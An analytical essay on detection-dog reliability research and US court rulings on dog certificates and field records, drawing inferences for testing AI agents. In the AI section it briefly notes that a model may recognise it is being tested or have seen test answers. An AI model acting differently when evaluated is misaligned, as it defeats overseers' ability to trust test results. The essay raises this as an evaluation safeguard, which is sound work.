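The group that found only the harmless odour at the school later detected explosives as well as the group that had been finding explosives all along. This result was not certain beforehand, because the dogs might have learned to search only for the harmless odour. Police can therefore use a harmless odour to keep dogs interested at sites where planting real explosives would be dangerous or forbidden.

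A suitable odour has to be rare, or the dog will alert to it in ordinary luggage. Maughan, Gadberry and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating canines*, recommend 1-bromooctane, a chemical that isn't known to occur in any drug or explosive. Handlers can also use it before a search to check that the dog is ready to work. But the more widely handlers use it, the less rare its smell will be in the places they search.

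Someone also has to hide the planted samples. DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues (2023) point out in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II* that these samples may alarm the public and that some private venues don't allow them. As an alternative, the researchers gave dogs free food after about two thirds of the trials, whatever the dog had done. This produced no significant improvement and tended to increase false alerts. Playing a tone that the dogs associated with food didn't improve accuracy either.

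Changing the training worked better. In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules* (2023), the same laboratory gradually reduced the share of training trials with a target from 80 to 20 percent for nine dogs. Another nine kept training with targets in 90 percent of trials. When both groups then worked with targets in 10 percent of trials, the first group found 98 percent of the targets and the second found 71 percent. The 98 percent figure excludes one dog whose performance collapsed in both rooms, so this training may not suit every dog.

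The researchers repeated the experiment with 23 certified explosives dogs and their usual handlers. On the first day, only two of the 20 trials had a target, and the teams gave the right answer 67 percent of the time. A handler who called every trial clear would have scored 90 percent. Since a team could miss at most two targets, most of its errors must have been false alerts or unfinished searches on blank trials.

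After three days of practice, the teams trained with fewer and fewer targets scored 93 percent, and those trained with many scored 82 percent. But the final tests had targets in at most 10 percent of trials, so a team that called every trial clear would again have scored at least 90 percent. The result is good evidence that training with fewer and fewer targets helped teams cope with blanks, but we can't tell much from these scores about how many explosives they would find.

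Many handlers could easily run more blank searches in training. DeChant and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 38 professional handlers, in which 75 percent ran at most one blank search per training session and 13 percent never ran any.

Dogs can also become less likely to alert if their alerts go unrewarded, which is a risk at work because a handler often can't tell whether an alert is right. In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, researchers stopped rewarding correct alerts for one session. Dogs trained with rewards alone detected 85 percent of targets and became less likely to alert as the session went on. Dogs trained with a marker, a signal that a reward is coming, detected 98 percent and showed no decline.

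### Tired dogs and new surroundings

Hard exercise can also make dogs miss faint odours. In *A canine model to evaluate the effect of exercise intensity and duration*, dogs exercised at 4 or 8 kilometres an hour and smelled samples of different strengths. For the first ten minutes, they found more than 80 percent of the samples at every strength and both speeds. After 20 minutes, they missed the faintest odour every time at the faster speed but found it more than 75 percent of the time at the slower speed. They still detected stronger odours about equally well at both speeds.

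A certification test made up of short searches could easily miss this problem. Standard 092 allows two minutes for every ten bags, but Aviles-Rosa and colleagues report that working dogs may search for 45 minutes or more at a time.

Unfamiliar surroundings can lower performance even when the dog is fresh and keen. *Diving in Nose First* (Rutter, Howell and colleagues, 2021) followed 13 volunteers whose pet dogs had learned to find myrrh oil indoors. The teams moved to a sports field and later to bushland, and in each new setting they found about 20 percent fewer targets than in familiar ones. Several weeks of training in a setting typically raised the share they found by 10 to 20 percent. Some of the improvement on the sports field may have come from extra search time, because teams had five minutes for the first search and ten for the later ones.

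In *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, Mallikarjun, Swartz and colleagues (2023) trained three pet dogs to tell the droppings of deer with chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease, from those of healthy deer. They tested the dogs in a laboratory on a wheel of sample jars and, after further training, outdoors with jars buried in the ground.

| | Laboratory | Field |
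|---|---|---|
| Infected samples detected | 6 of 15 (40%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| False alerts on healthy samples | 5 of 65 (8%) | 14 of 78 (18%) |

The dogs' detection rate was much higher in the field, but they also gave false alerts more than twice as often. With so few samples, either change could be due to chance. If both are real, the dogs may simply have become more willing to alert. An alert multiplied the odds of infection by about five in the laboratory and about four in the field, so a field alert was no stronger as evidence.

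Mallikarjun and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar search area caused the extra false alerts. The one dog they tested on familiar ground gave the fewest, three compared with five and six for the other two. The extra outdoor training probably helped detection, since the dogs did much better than before on samples from deer in the early stage of the disease. The field figures leave out infected samples that dogs never reached because of handlers' mistakes, so they slightly overstate the teams' performance.

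The handlers had to say whether they believed each alert. They believed all eight correct alerts but only eight of the 14 false ones. If they had reported only the alerts they believed, the false alert rate would have been about 10 percent, close to the laboratory figure.

The target may also differ from the one used in training. *An Evaluation of Detection Dog Generalization to a Large Quantity* followed a case in which two certified dogs failed to detect 13 kilograms of explosive. The researchers tested seven teams in a similar setting, and every team alerted to the usual training sample, so the setting didn't explain the failure. Most dogs also alerted to 30 grams of the explosive that the first two had missed, but after training on that amount, most still didn't alert to the 13 kilograms.

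These dogs seem to have needed explicit training to detect a much larger quantity, as if it were a different target rather than an easier version of the same one. The usual minimum sample under Standard 092 is about 115 grams, so a dog could pass without ever encountering a quantity like the one in this case.

Brief practice often reduces such gaps. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, 13 teams found 27 percent of the explosives in sealed parcels before brief training and 61 percent afterward. The teams that Karpinsky and colleagues tested on taped boxes also improved quickly, so an agency that knows where its dogs will work can prepare them for those conditions.

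### What carries over to AI agents

These dog studies don't mention AI agents, so the comparison is an inference. It mostly fails for extinction, the weakening of a trained response that goes unrewarded. If a developer gives a fixed model 10,000 clean files and then a flawed one, each in a fresh session, the model is as likely to flag the flawed file as if it had come first. It has no memory of the clean files and no motivation that could decline.

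The answer could be different if the agent reads all the files in one long session or keeps notes between sessions. Its earlier findings then become part of its input, and a note that a folder is always clean might lead it to skip that folder, much as the dogs neglected path B. A developer could check this by putting the same flawed file early in some sessions and late in others.

Retraining could also produce something like extinction. Suppose a bank keeps training its fraud agent on its own payments, of which 999 in 1,000 are legitimate. An agent that approved every payment would be right 99.9 percent of the time, so training that rewards only overall accuracy may teach the agent to flag fewer payments. The agent would then resemble the four dogs that became more inclined to respond that no target was there.

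### Errors over many steps

Long tasks cause a different problem for agents. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. With 99 percent success per step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
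|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that scores 90 percent on ten-step test tasks could therefore complete only 37 percent of a customer's hundred-step tasks. The drop would come from the longer tasks rather than fatigue, because the agent would be no worse at any single step. The table also shows that small improvements can be valuable, since raising success per step from 99 to 99.9 percent lifts the hundred-step figure from 37 to 90 percent.

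Real agents differ from these figures, mainly because they can correct themselves. A coding agent may run its program, see it crash and fix the mistake. If an agent with 99 percent success per step repairs half of its errors, its effective rate rises to 99.5 percent, and it completes 61 percent of hundred-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90 percent. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that most models' scores held up when tools failed at random, which suggests that agents can work around at least some faults.

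Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 98 percent of steps right on the other half. It averages 99 percent per step and completes about 57 percent of hundred-step tasks, which is more than if the same errors were spread evenly, because they fall on fewer tasks. Errors clustered this way in the 2026 exam by Kelly and colleagues, though its short questions are only a loose guide to long tasks.

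Other features of long tasks also reduce reliability. An agent that misreads a file early on may base dozens of later steps on the mistake, even if each step is sensible in itself. Some errors can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no backup. If the agent notices nine in ten of its errors but can't reverse a tenth of those it notices, its success rate on hundred-step tasks falls from 90 to about 83 percent.

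Most of the agents in the 2026 survey by Pan and colleagues ran for no more than ten steps before a person intervened, so we can learn little from their records about how they would perform over 100 steps alone. A developer could test this by giving an agent tasks of 10, 50 and 200 steps that are otherwise alike and comparing its results with the predictions in the table.

### When the agent or its surroundings change

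A test also measures the agent in its surroundings on one date. The software in a sandbox stays as it was that day, but on real websites buttons move, forms are renamed and new checks appear. Suppose an agent depends on five outside services, and each has an independent 20 percent chance per year of changing in a way that breaks the agent's routine. The chance of at least one such change is 67 percent within a year and 96 percent over a three-year certificate.

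Some agents will cope with such changes, as some dogs coped with new places. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, many models handled changed data formats better than reworded instructions. Retesting an agent may therefore be more important after a small edit to its standing instructions than after a change in the layout of its data.

Replacing the model is a bigger change. Suppose the old version completes 80 of 100 test tasks and the new one completes 85. All 15 tasks that the new version fails could be ones the old version completed. A firm that uses the agent only for those 15 tasks would go from complete success to complete failure, even though the overall score rose.

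A dog changes with every shift, and its handler can't return it to the state it was in when it passed. An AI agent's owner can keep the tested version, if the vendor still offers it, or rerun the whole test after each update. But the vendor's new test won't cover instructions the owner has rewritten or tools the owner has added, so the owner has to test those as well.

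## How courts have weighed certificates against field records

In the United States, police may search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, and an alert by a reliable dog is enough on its own. If they find drugs after an alert, the driver can ask a court to exclude the drugs as evidence. The judge then has to decide how far to trust the dog's certificate and how far to trust its field record. If the judge finds that the dog was unreliable and the officers had no other good reason to search, the drugs are usually excluded.

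The US Supreme Court has refused to set a percentage for the "fair probability" that probable cause requires. *Probable Cause on a Leash* (Phipps, 2014) cites a 1982 survey that asked 166 federal judges to give a percentage. Their answers averaged 44.5 percent, and 148 of them answered between 30 and 60, but at least two said 10 and one said 90. A dog like Payk, whose alerts led to drugs 43 percent of the time, would have met the threshold of some of these judges but not others.

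### The infallible dog and Florida's rule

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether police need some suspicion of drugs before they use a dog. While one state trooper wrote a driver a warning for speeding, another walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, which contained marijuana, and the driver received a 12-year sentence. The majority held that police need no such suspicion, because a sniff by a well-trained dog reveals only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to keep private.

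Justice David Souter disagreed, writing, "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction." He pointed to a study Illinois had cited, in which dogs gave false positives 12.5 to 60 percent of the time, depending on how long they searched. Those figures came from artificial tests, so his doubts didn't depend on field records.

A FindLaw commentator called Souter's argument irrelevant because a dog's mistakes have no bearing on whether a sniff counts as a search. The majority had similarly noted that a mistaken alert does not itself reveal anything private. Both are right about the sniff, but officers open the car after a mistaken alert just as they do after a correct one, so the error rate matters a great deal to whether an alert justifies opening it.

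The Florida Supreme Court faced that issue in 2011. In 2006, Officer William Wheetley had stopped Clayton Harris for an expired licence plate, and Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the door handle of Harris's truck. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

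The Florida judges ruled that training and a certificate were not enough to show that a dog was reliable. Prosecutors also had to explain what the certificate meant, describe the handler's experience and produce the dog's field record. JURIST's *Florida Supreme Court Erred in Drug Dog Ruling* (2012) quotes the requirement that this record include "failures", meaning unverified alerts. The judges reasoned that Florida had no uniform standard for certifying dogs, and that a certificate doesn't account for handler error or residual odour. They also thought it unfair to make drivers prove a dog unreliable when the police held all the records.

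In *Wiggs v. State* (2011), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal applied the new rule to Zuul, a dog certified by the National Police Canine Association. Certification required a score of 75 percent, and Zuul had never alerted in training on a vehicle with no drugs planted in it. In his first three months on the road, he sniffed 17 cars and alerted on 14. Deputies found drugs in four of those 14, including one driven by James Wiggs.

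The prosecution claimed that Zuul had been right every time, because his handler had noted some connection with drugs for each of the ten cars where deputies found nothing. For five of those cars, the connection was only an unspecified "drug history". The court accepted just one explanation, for a car in which the handler himself had smelled burnt marijuana. This raised Zuul's record to five correct alerts out of 14, or 36 percent. The court still considered that too low and excluded the cocaine that deputies had found in Wiggs's car.

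Zuul's frequent alerts are another reason for doubt. He alerted on 14 of 17 cars, so even if he never missed drugs, a car he alerted on was at most about 1.2 times (17/14) as likely to contain them as a car picked at random from the 17.

Judge Chris Altenbernd agreed with the result only because he thought the Florida Supreme Court's rule required it. Wiggs had been sweating heavily and had told the officer that he had recently been in prison for a drug offence. Altenbernd thought these facts and Zuul's alert should have been enough to justify the search. He also hoped a 36 percent accuracy rate would justify a search if the dog were looking for explosives at an airport. His example shows why no single hit rate can be right for every dog, because the harm from a needless search or a missed target varies so much.

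### What a field record leaves out

In 2013, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Florida ruling in *Florida v. Harris*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. She objected that Florida had created a "strict evidentiary checklist", when judges are supposed to consider all the circumstances together and let strong evidence of one kind make up for missing evidence of another. She also wondered how Florida's rule could work for a rookie dog, which has no field record.

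That was enough to decide the case, but Kagan also argued that field records are usually poor evidence. If a dog fails to alert on a car containing drugs, officers normally don't search the car, so nobody learns of the mistake.

She was right about this, but it matters little to a driver whose car the dog did alert to. He needs to know how often searches after an alert find drugs, and a complete log of those searches can show that even if it leaves out the times the dog missed drugs.

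### Odour and drugs

Kagan considered another weakness of field records more relevant to Harris, which is that a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the dog was wrong. The dog may have smelled hidden drugs or residual odour. Harris regularly cooked and used methamphetamine, so Aldo had probably smelled residue from Harris's hands on the door handle.

This is a good reason not to count every empty search as the dog's mistake. Phipps makes that error when he says that the New South Wales dogs had a "false positive rate" of 74 percent, which is the share of searches that found nothing. The same Australian review came up at the hearing in *Harris*, where Justice Sonia Sotomayor said she was "deeply troubled" by a figure of 12 percent, which was one dog's hit rate. The average was 26 percent.

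To search a car, officers need probable cause to believe that it contains drugs or other evidence now. Phipps therefore argues that a dog that responds to old odours is a less reliable basis for a search, even if its nose is excellent. He criticises a 2004 ruling that treated a dog's ability to detect drugs up to 72 hours after they were gone as a strength. A dog that is always right about odour will get a perfect score in a certification test, even if most of the cars it alerts on no longer contain drugs.

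Kagan replied in a footnote that the "mere chance" that the drugs are gone usually doesn't matter, because a well-trained dog's alert still makes it fairly probable that officers will find drugs or evidence of a drug crime. This is the weakest step in her argument, because how often the drugs are gone is a factual question that an ordinary certification test can't answer. The assessor puts out drugs and blanks, and doesn't sample cars that still smell of drugs that are no longer there. Searches of real cars are much better evidence of how often this happens, even though they can't show whether the dog made a mistake.

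### How much the tester knows

Kagan's main argument for controlled tests was that their designers know where the drugs are, so they can recognise both misses and false alerts. She concluded that tests are the better measure of a dog's reliability.

This argument is strong when the aim is to measure how well a team detects odour, provided the test includes enough blanks and nobody gives away the answer. Aldo's records were not very good evidence that either condition was met. His certificate had expired the year before the first stop, so the prosecution relied heavily on his weekly training. Wheetley had hidden the drugs for those exercises and presumably knew where they were. The logs showed that Aldo always found them and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two possible grades.

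According to the Florida Second District Court of Appeal, the Florida Supreme Court had noted that the prosecution never established whether Aldo gave false alerts in training. The records were therefore much better evidence of his detection rate than of his false alert rate. The false alert rate matters more to a driver when few cars contain drugs. Harris's lawyers did not question the lack of blind testing until the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which refused to consider the argument because they had not raised it at trial.

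Kagan required a certificate to come from a "bona fide" organisation but set no minimum standard for its tests. Phipps reports that a Florida sheriff's office passed dogs at 70 percent, while US Customs required 100 percent. One federal appeals court had ruled in 2011 that judges should examine the certifying organisation rather than the individual dog. Phipps favours a uniform minimum standard, so that a certificate means roughly the same thing everywhere.

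Phipps also points out that the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common drugs are in the cars the dog sniffs. No certificate can show how common they are, however strict its standard, and when drugs are rare, many of the dog's alerts may be false.

### What police gain from an alert

Kagan also argued that police have a strong reason to use good training and certification programmes, because inaccurate dogs waste officers' time and expose them to unnecessary risk.

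This is plausible for officers who have hundreds of cars to check and no idea which contain drugs, but less so for an officer who already suspects a particular driver and has no legal ground for a search. An alert is useful to that officer whether or not it is correct. In Larry Bentley's case, the government conceded that police would have lacked probable cause without Lex's alert, although Wood thought it might have conceded too quickly.

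Lex's handler rewarded him every time he alerted in the field, which taught the dog that alerting would bring a reward even when there were no drugs. Wood called this "a terrible way to promote accurate detection". The practice shows at least that handlers don't always act on their police force's interest in accuracy.

Police may also have a financial motive. Under civil forfeiture laws, they can seize cash or other property if they have probable cause to connect it with a crime, even if nobody is convicted. Phipps argues that an alert can supply that connection when the search finds no drugs. He cites nearly $1.8 billion in federal civil and criminal forfeitures in 2010, but that total isn't limited to cases with dogs. It is evidence that police could profit from frequent alerts, but not that they choose or train dogs to give them. The same police force may well have both this motive and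 the one in Kagan's argument.

### A presumption that a driver can challenge

Under *Harris*, a judge can presume that a dog's alert gives probable cause if a bona fide organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test. The judge can also presume this without a certificate if the dog has recently and successfully completed a training course that tested it. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that the driver can produce evidence against it. If the prosecution has good evidence from controlled settings and the driver doesn't contest it, the judge should find probable cause.

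A driver can contest a dog's certificate by arguing that the test was too easy or badly designed, examining how the dog and handler performed in it, questioning the handler, or calling an expert. He can also challenge the alert on his own car, for instance by arguing that the handler cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Kagan accepted that the dog's field history "may sometimes be relevant". After her ruling, the Florida Supreme Court withdrew its 2011 opinion, according to Justia's *Harris v. State*.

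Bentley used nearly all of these methods and still lost. His lawyers questioned Lex's handler and the founder of the institute that had trained the dog, and they called their own expert. They also showed that Lex had failed two simulated vehicle searches in 2012, after which the police took the dog off patrol for two weeks. The trial judge believed the government's experts instead. Wood noted that *Harris* doesn't specify how much weight judges should give each kind of evidence or what they should do when the evidence is balanced.

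Wood thought Lex's hit rate of 59.5 percent would have been enough even without *Harris*. Her court had held that 62 percent met the stricter standard of "more likely than not", and she cited other federal appeals courts that had accepted 57 and 43 percent. She warned that this should not become a "race to the bottom" and that poor training could still lead judges to exclude evidence. But a court that looks only at the hit rate may not notice when much of it comes from officers calling the dog to suspicious cars, as Lex's did.

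### Who gets to see the field record

The Idaho Supreme Court's *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton* (2023) dealt with a driver who couldn't use a dog's field record because the police refused to hand it over. Edo, a Boise police dog, had alerted on Shawna Pendleton's car, and officers found methamphetamine and other drugs. Her lawyer had collected videos of Edo at work, which showed him walking straight to a door handle, sniffing briefly and looking to his handler for confirmation. The trial judge watched them and was not convinced that "the dog's working".

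The judge first ordered the police to hand over a year of videos and reports, then reduced this to four months. The prosecution objected that even four months was too burdensome but gave no details of the time or cost. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld the order. It noted that *Harris* calls field records easy to misinterpret but doesn't forbid lawyers to obtain them. Pendleton had also given a specific reason for wanting them. The videos suggested that Edo might have learned to alert on every car.

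Federal courts have disagreed about how easily a driver should be able to get a dog's field records. In *United States v. Foreste* (2015), one appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to refuse them because they "don't tell you anything". Another has required drivers to show some reason to doubt the alert first. This requirement can be circular, because a driver may need the field records to show that reason. Pendleton avoided the problem only because her lawyer had found videos elsewhere.

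Her case didn't settle whether Edo was reliable. She later asked the trial court to exclude the drugs because Edo had touched her door handles with his nose, which she said was a trespass. The judge agreed, but the Idaho Court of Appeals reversed the decision in *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton* (2025). The Idaho Supreme Court then agreed to review the case and scheduled a hearing for May 2026.

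### A perfect certificate and three finds in seven

Joshua Barritt did get field records, and his only argument was that they showed officers had found drugs or related evidence after just three of seven alerts by the dog, Payk. As the Idaho Supreme Court emphasised in January 2026, he did not challenge Payk's certification, training or handling, or dispute that the dog had smelled drugs in his car.

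Payk's handler, Deputy Stephen Craig, had an explanation for each of the other four. In one car, he smelled marijuana himself. In another, he noticed several air fresheners, and the driver had a history of marijuana use. The third driver had a brother who smoked marijuana and used the car. In the fourth case, Craig learned nothing from interviewing the occupants but found records of a long drug history. The trial judge called his explanations "very valid".

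The judges in *Wiggs* had heard similar explanations and accepted only the one based on what the deputy had smelled. Payk would have been right four times out of seven by their method.

| | Zuul, Florida, 2011 | Payk, Idaho, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result needed for certification | 75% | All targets found, no false alerts |
| Cars sniffed in the field record | 17 | 9 |
| Alerts | 14 | 7 |
| Searches that found drugs or drug evidence | 4 (29%) | 3 (43%) |
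| Was the alert enough for a search? | No | Yes |

The two hit rates are so uncertain that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The law better explains the different rulings. Florida's judges followed a rule that gave the field record special importance, while Idaho's followed *Harris*.

The Florida judges had good reason to be sceptical of the handlers' explanations. Craig testified that he wouldn't consider an alert bad just because he found no drugs, since he couldn't ask Payk what the dog had smelled. Phipps describes a handler in an earlier case who went further and credited his dog with 100 percent accuracy by attributing every empty search to residual odour. A record in which no result can count against the dog is not evidence that the dog is accurate. A better check would be how often drivers have a similar history when the dog does not alert on their cars.

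The Idaho justices also relied on the rule that courts don't judge probable cause by what a search later finds. The rule makes sense for the search of Barritt's car, because Craig couldn't have known the result beforehand, but it is a poor reason to disregard the six earlier alerts, whose results Craig knew. Counting the search of Barritt's car slightly improves Payk's record, because the drugs found there are one of the three finds. Before that search, officers had found something after only two of six alerts, or 33 percent.

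The court added that in *Harris* the Supreme Court had not endorsed a challenge based only on field performance. This may go further than Kagan's opinion did. Aldo's handler had kept no record of unsuccessful alerts, so the justices never had to weigh a complete field record against a test. If field results can't overcome a certificate by themselves, a driver who could document hundreds of searches where the dog alerted but no drugs were found would also lose, unless he could find a fault in the dog's training, its test or the alert on his car.

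Barritt did not challenge Payk's perfect score. He might have done better to ask how many samples Payk had to find and whether anyone present knew where they were. A dog with a fairly high error rate can still get a perfect score on a short test.

### How little seven alerts can show

A better reason to give Payk's field record little weight is that seven alerts are far too few to estimate a hit rate. If each search is independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run hit rate is about 10 to 82 percent with three finds in seven alerts, and about 4 to 78 percent with two in six. Both ranges include rates that almost any judge would accept and rates that most would reject.

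Zuul's record was longer but still weak evidence, because four finds in 14 alerts (29 percent) are compatible with a hit rate of about 8 to 58 percent. The *Wiggs* court was therefore too confident when it called 29 percent "clearly insufficient" to establish reliability. It could still reasonably rule against the prosecution, because the prosecution had the burden of showing that Zuul was reliable. In *Barritt*, the certificate had already satisfied that burden, so the same uncertainty counted against the driver.

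Judges could reduce the uncertainty by ordering the police to disclose longer records. Payk gave seven alerts in 15 days. At that rate, four months of records, as in *Pendleton*, would contain about 57 alerts and give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for a hit rate near 50 percent. A year would contain about 170 alerts and reduce the margin to 7.5 points. Federal public defenders in Idaho told the *Pendleton* court that they generally receive about a year of records, so asking for that much wouldn't be unusual.

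### Canada's approach and Florida's hemp problem

Canadian law gives a dog's past performance a clearer role. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada treated it as relevant to whether an alert justifies further action, although prosecutors don't have to prove that the dog is infallible. Canadian police also need reasonable suspicion before using a dog, because courts there treat a sniff as a search. That requirement should raise the hit rate, since a larger share of the people sniffed will have drugs. It may also make the handler expect drugs, which increases the risk of cueing.

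A change in the law can also make an alert weaker evidence, even if the dog hasn't changed. In *Stephon Ford v. State of Florida* (2025), decided by Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal, a dog called Polo had alerted on a hired car, and police found marijuana, cocaine and other drugs in a passenger's bag. Nobody disputed Polo's training, but he couldn't distinguish illegal marijuana from hemp and medical marijuana, which Florida had legalised. He also gave the same alert for cannabis as for cocaine.

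The court held that the dog's alert alone no longer gave probable cause, because the dog might have smelled something legal. Ford still lost his appeal, because the officers had reasonably followed the law as it stood in 2020. One judge suggested that police could solve the problem by training dogs not to alert to cannabis or asking questions to rule out legal cannabis. The ruling applied only in the court's district and conflicted with the approach of another Florida appeals court.

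Polo would presumably have scored as well on his annual drug test after legalisation as before. But the test would have become less relevant, because a correct response to cannabis was no longer good evidence of a crime.

### Machines that raise suspicion

Law professor Michael Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) examined software that more closely resembles the drug dog. It learns from government data to identify people who are likely to be committing crimes, and so takes over from police officers the judgement of whether a set of facts adds up to suspicion. Rich concluded that existing search law could not deal with such software adequately and proposed safeguards outside the courts to ensure its accuracy.

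Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, machine-generated evidence offered at trial without an expert witness would have to meet much the same reliability tests as expert testimony. The federal courts published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under their usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

This is much stricter than the presumption for dogs, and there is a reasonable argument for the difference. In *Wiggs*, Altenbernd compared drug dogs with breathalysers. A breathalyser result may be the main evidence that convicts a driver, while a dog's alert only helps an officer decide whether to search. By the same reasoning, an AI system that suggests which payments an investigator should examine needs less proof of reliability than one whose output helps convict someone.

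SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, was closer to the *Harris* presumption. It would have given AI developers some legal protection against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model, but it did not pass that year. Under such a law, someone injured by a certified agent could be in much the same position as Barritt, with evidence of the agent's failures in use but none about the certification test.

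### Which arguments hold when everything is logged

None of the dog rulings concerned AI agents, so applying Kagan's arguments to agents is an inference. Her point about misses is much weaker for an agent, because a firm with full logs can check a sample of the cases where the agent reported nothing wrong.

Unverified alerts are a smaller problem with AI agents than with dogs, but they are still a problem. An odour fades, and nobody can later establish what the dog smelled. When an agent reports a security flaw, someone else can still examine the code. They may disagree about what they find, as curl's maintainers and the outside security firms seem to have done about what counts as a valid report. Even an exact log of what the agent did may not settle whether it was right.

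Kagan's claim that testers know the truth still holds when AI agents are tested on tasks with a clear answer. Tests are also the only safe way to learn how an agent behaves in rare and dangerous situations. But she assumed that controlled tests are free of the inaccuracies that affect field records. An AI model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may detect that it is being tested, so a court would need to know how the developer guarded against both.

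Her remark about the rookie dog applies more strongly to agents than to dogs. A dog may work for years after its first few months, but a developer may replace an agent's model several times a year. Each new version starts without a field record, and the old version's record may be a poor guide to it. A rule that always required field records would keep every new version out of use, including those safer than their predecessors.

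The argument from incentives depends on who suffers from the agent's mistakes. A firm whose agent sends customers the wrong goods will soon want a better one. An insurer whose agent wrongly rejects claims may save money, at least until customers complain or sue. The insurer is then like the officer who benefits from any alert on a suspicious car, so its choice of agent is weak evidence that the agent is accurate.

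The Florida judges' concern about who holds the records is also more serious for agents than for dogs. Pendleton's lawyer could collect police videos independently, but a customer usually can't see an agent's logs or learn how often it has failed other people. If a certificate is to create a presumption in the developer's favour, the other side needs access to both the test results and the logs to have much chance of rebutting it.

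## How to combine test results with field records

Judges usually have to work with whatever records the police kept, but an agency that runs dogs or a firm that runs AI agents can decide in advance what to measure. It therefore needn't choose between a certificate and a search log. Certification tests take place in artificial conditions, and search logs contain few cases where the correct answer is known, so the obvious remedy is to include some cases with known answers in real work.

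### Planting targets and blanks

A tester can hide an explosive in one of the bags that a dog team is about to search anyway, without telling the handler. If the dog doesn't alert to that bag, the tester knows it missed the explosive, and the crowd, the noise and the long run of harmless bags are all real. One handler told Sucher and colleagues that teams sometimes search about 500 cars, all of them blank, and that it is hard to create a training exercise like that. Planting a target during a real search of that length avoids the need to stage one.

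Testers can also plant blanks. For example, an undercover officer could drive a car that has never held drugs through a checkpoint and act nervous. Any alert would be false, and the results would show whether the handler's suspicion was affecting the dog. Even a double-blind certification test may miss this effect.

Planted explosives helped keep dogs searching in the school experiment by Porritt and colleagues, so an agency that often tests its dogs this way will also improve their performance. The test results still apply while the tests continue, but the detection rate may drop if they stop.

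### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, began testing its explosives dogs covertly in April 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme two years later.

According to GAO's *TSA Explosives Detection Canine Program* (2013), TSA coordinators ran 159 covert tests in 2011. The TSA only counted how many teams passed and failed (the pass rates are secret), so it didn't know whether the dogs tended to miss particular explosives or did worse in particular places. It suspended the tests in May 2012 because it was short of coordinators.

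A fuller analysis would also have been limited by the number of tests. If about 80 percent of teams pass, 159 tests give the programme's pass rate to within about 6 percentage points. Dividing the tests equally among six kinds of explosive would widen the margin to about 15 points for each kind. The TSA had more than 750 teams, so most had no covert test that year, and a single pass or fail is very weak evidence about one dog.

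TSA handlers could also check an alert by swabbing the item and sending the sample to a laboratory to be tested for traces of explosive. They did so for only 8 percent of the alerts they recorded in 2011 after the TSA issued its guidance on swabs. The TSA replied that handlers had entered 49 percent of the alerts incorrectly and that its guidance didn't require swabs for the rest.

Handlers had settled almost half of the swab-eligible alerts on the spot, by finding something that smelled like an explosive the dogs knew. The TSA couldn't say what had happened in the others. A negative swab doesn't prove that a dog was wrong, because the handler may have swabbed the wrong part of the item. But a positive swab can confirm that a dog smelled explosives in a bag with no bomb in it, which an ordinary search log can't do.

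The TSA resumed covert testing in July 2013. When a team fails, its supervisor now has to look for an explanation in the team's training records, according to GAO's *Explosives Detection Canines* (2014). The TSA also told GAO that teams must train on every explosive in every type of search area every 45 days.

The TSA refused to make one comparison that GAO had asked for, between dogs specially trained to screen passengers and ordinary explosives dogs. It began using the specially trained dogs in 2011, before measuring how well they worked at airports. The TSA said that putting ordinary dogs into an unfamiliar setting could create legal liability, although GAO pointed out that these dogs already worked close to passengers. Without the comparison, the TSA can't know how much the special training adds.

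Later audits suggest that the covert tests exposed weaknesses that certification had not. All the passenger-screening teams working in 2018 held a current certificate. Yet in the TSA's own tests, dogs didn't always detect planted explosives during real screening, according to *TSA's Challenges with Passenger Screening Canine Teams* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. A separate TSA division tested teams at 24 airports in early 2017 and found they needed significant improvement. The TSA responded by redesigning checkpoint queues to give the dogs more room.

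The results are blacked out in the published audit, so outsiders can't compare them with certification scores. This secrecy is understandable, since the results could show terrorists which explosives the dogs miss, but it also makes a problem easier for an agency to leave alone. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified report on covert tests of airport checkpoints (not dogs) that stalled inside the department.

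The Washington Times (2020) reported that the TSA's head, David Pekoske, defended the programme by saying that dogs had screened more than 30 million passengers in 2019. He didn't say how many explosives they had found. Bombs are so rare that we could learn little about the dogs from that number anyway, and the covert tests are much better evidence.

But a covert test covers only what the tester can plant. The TSA was training its dogs on 13 explosives, while its experts had listed more than 300 threats. Some of the others are too dangerous to carry through an airport or to let a dog sniff, so neither certification nor covert testing can show whether dogs would find them.

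The most recent of these audits, DHS OIG's *TSA Did Not Assess Its Explosives Detection Canine Team Program* (2021), confirms that unannounced tests were continuing. Officials still had not combined their various measures into an evaluation of the whole programme.

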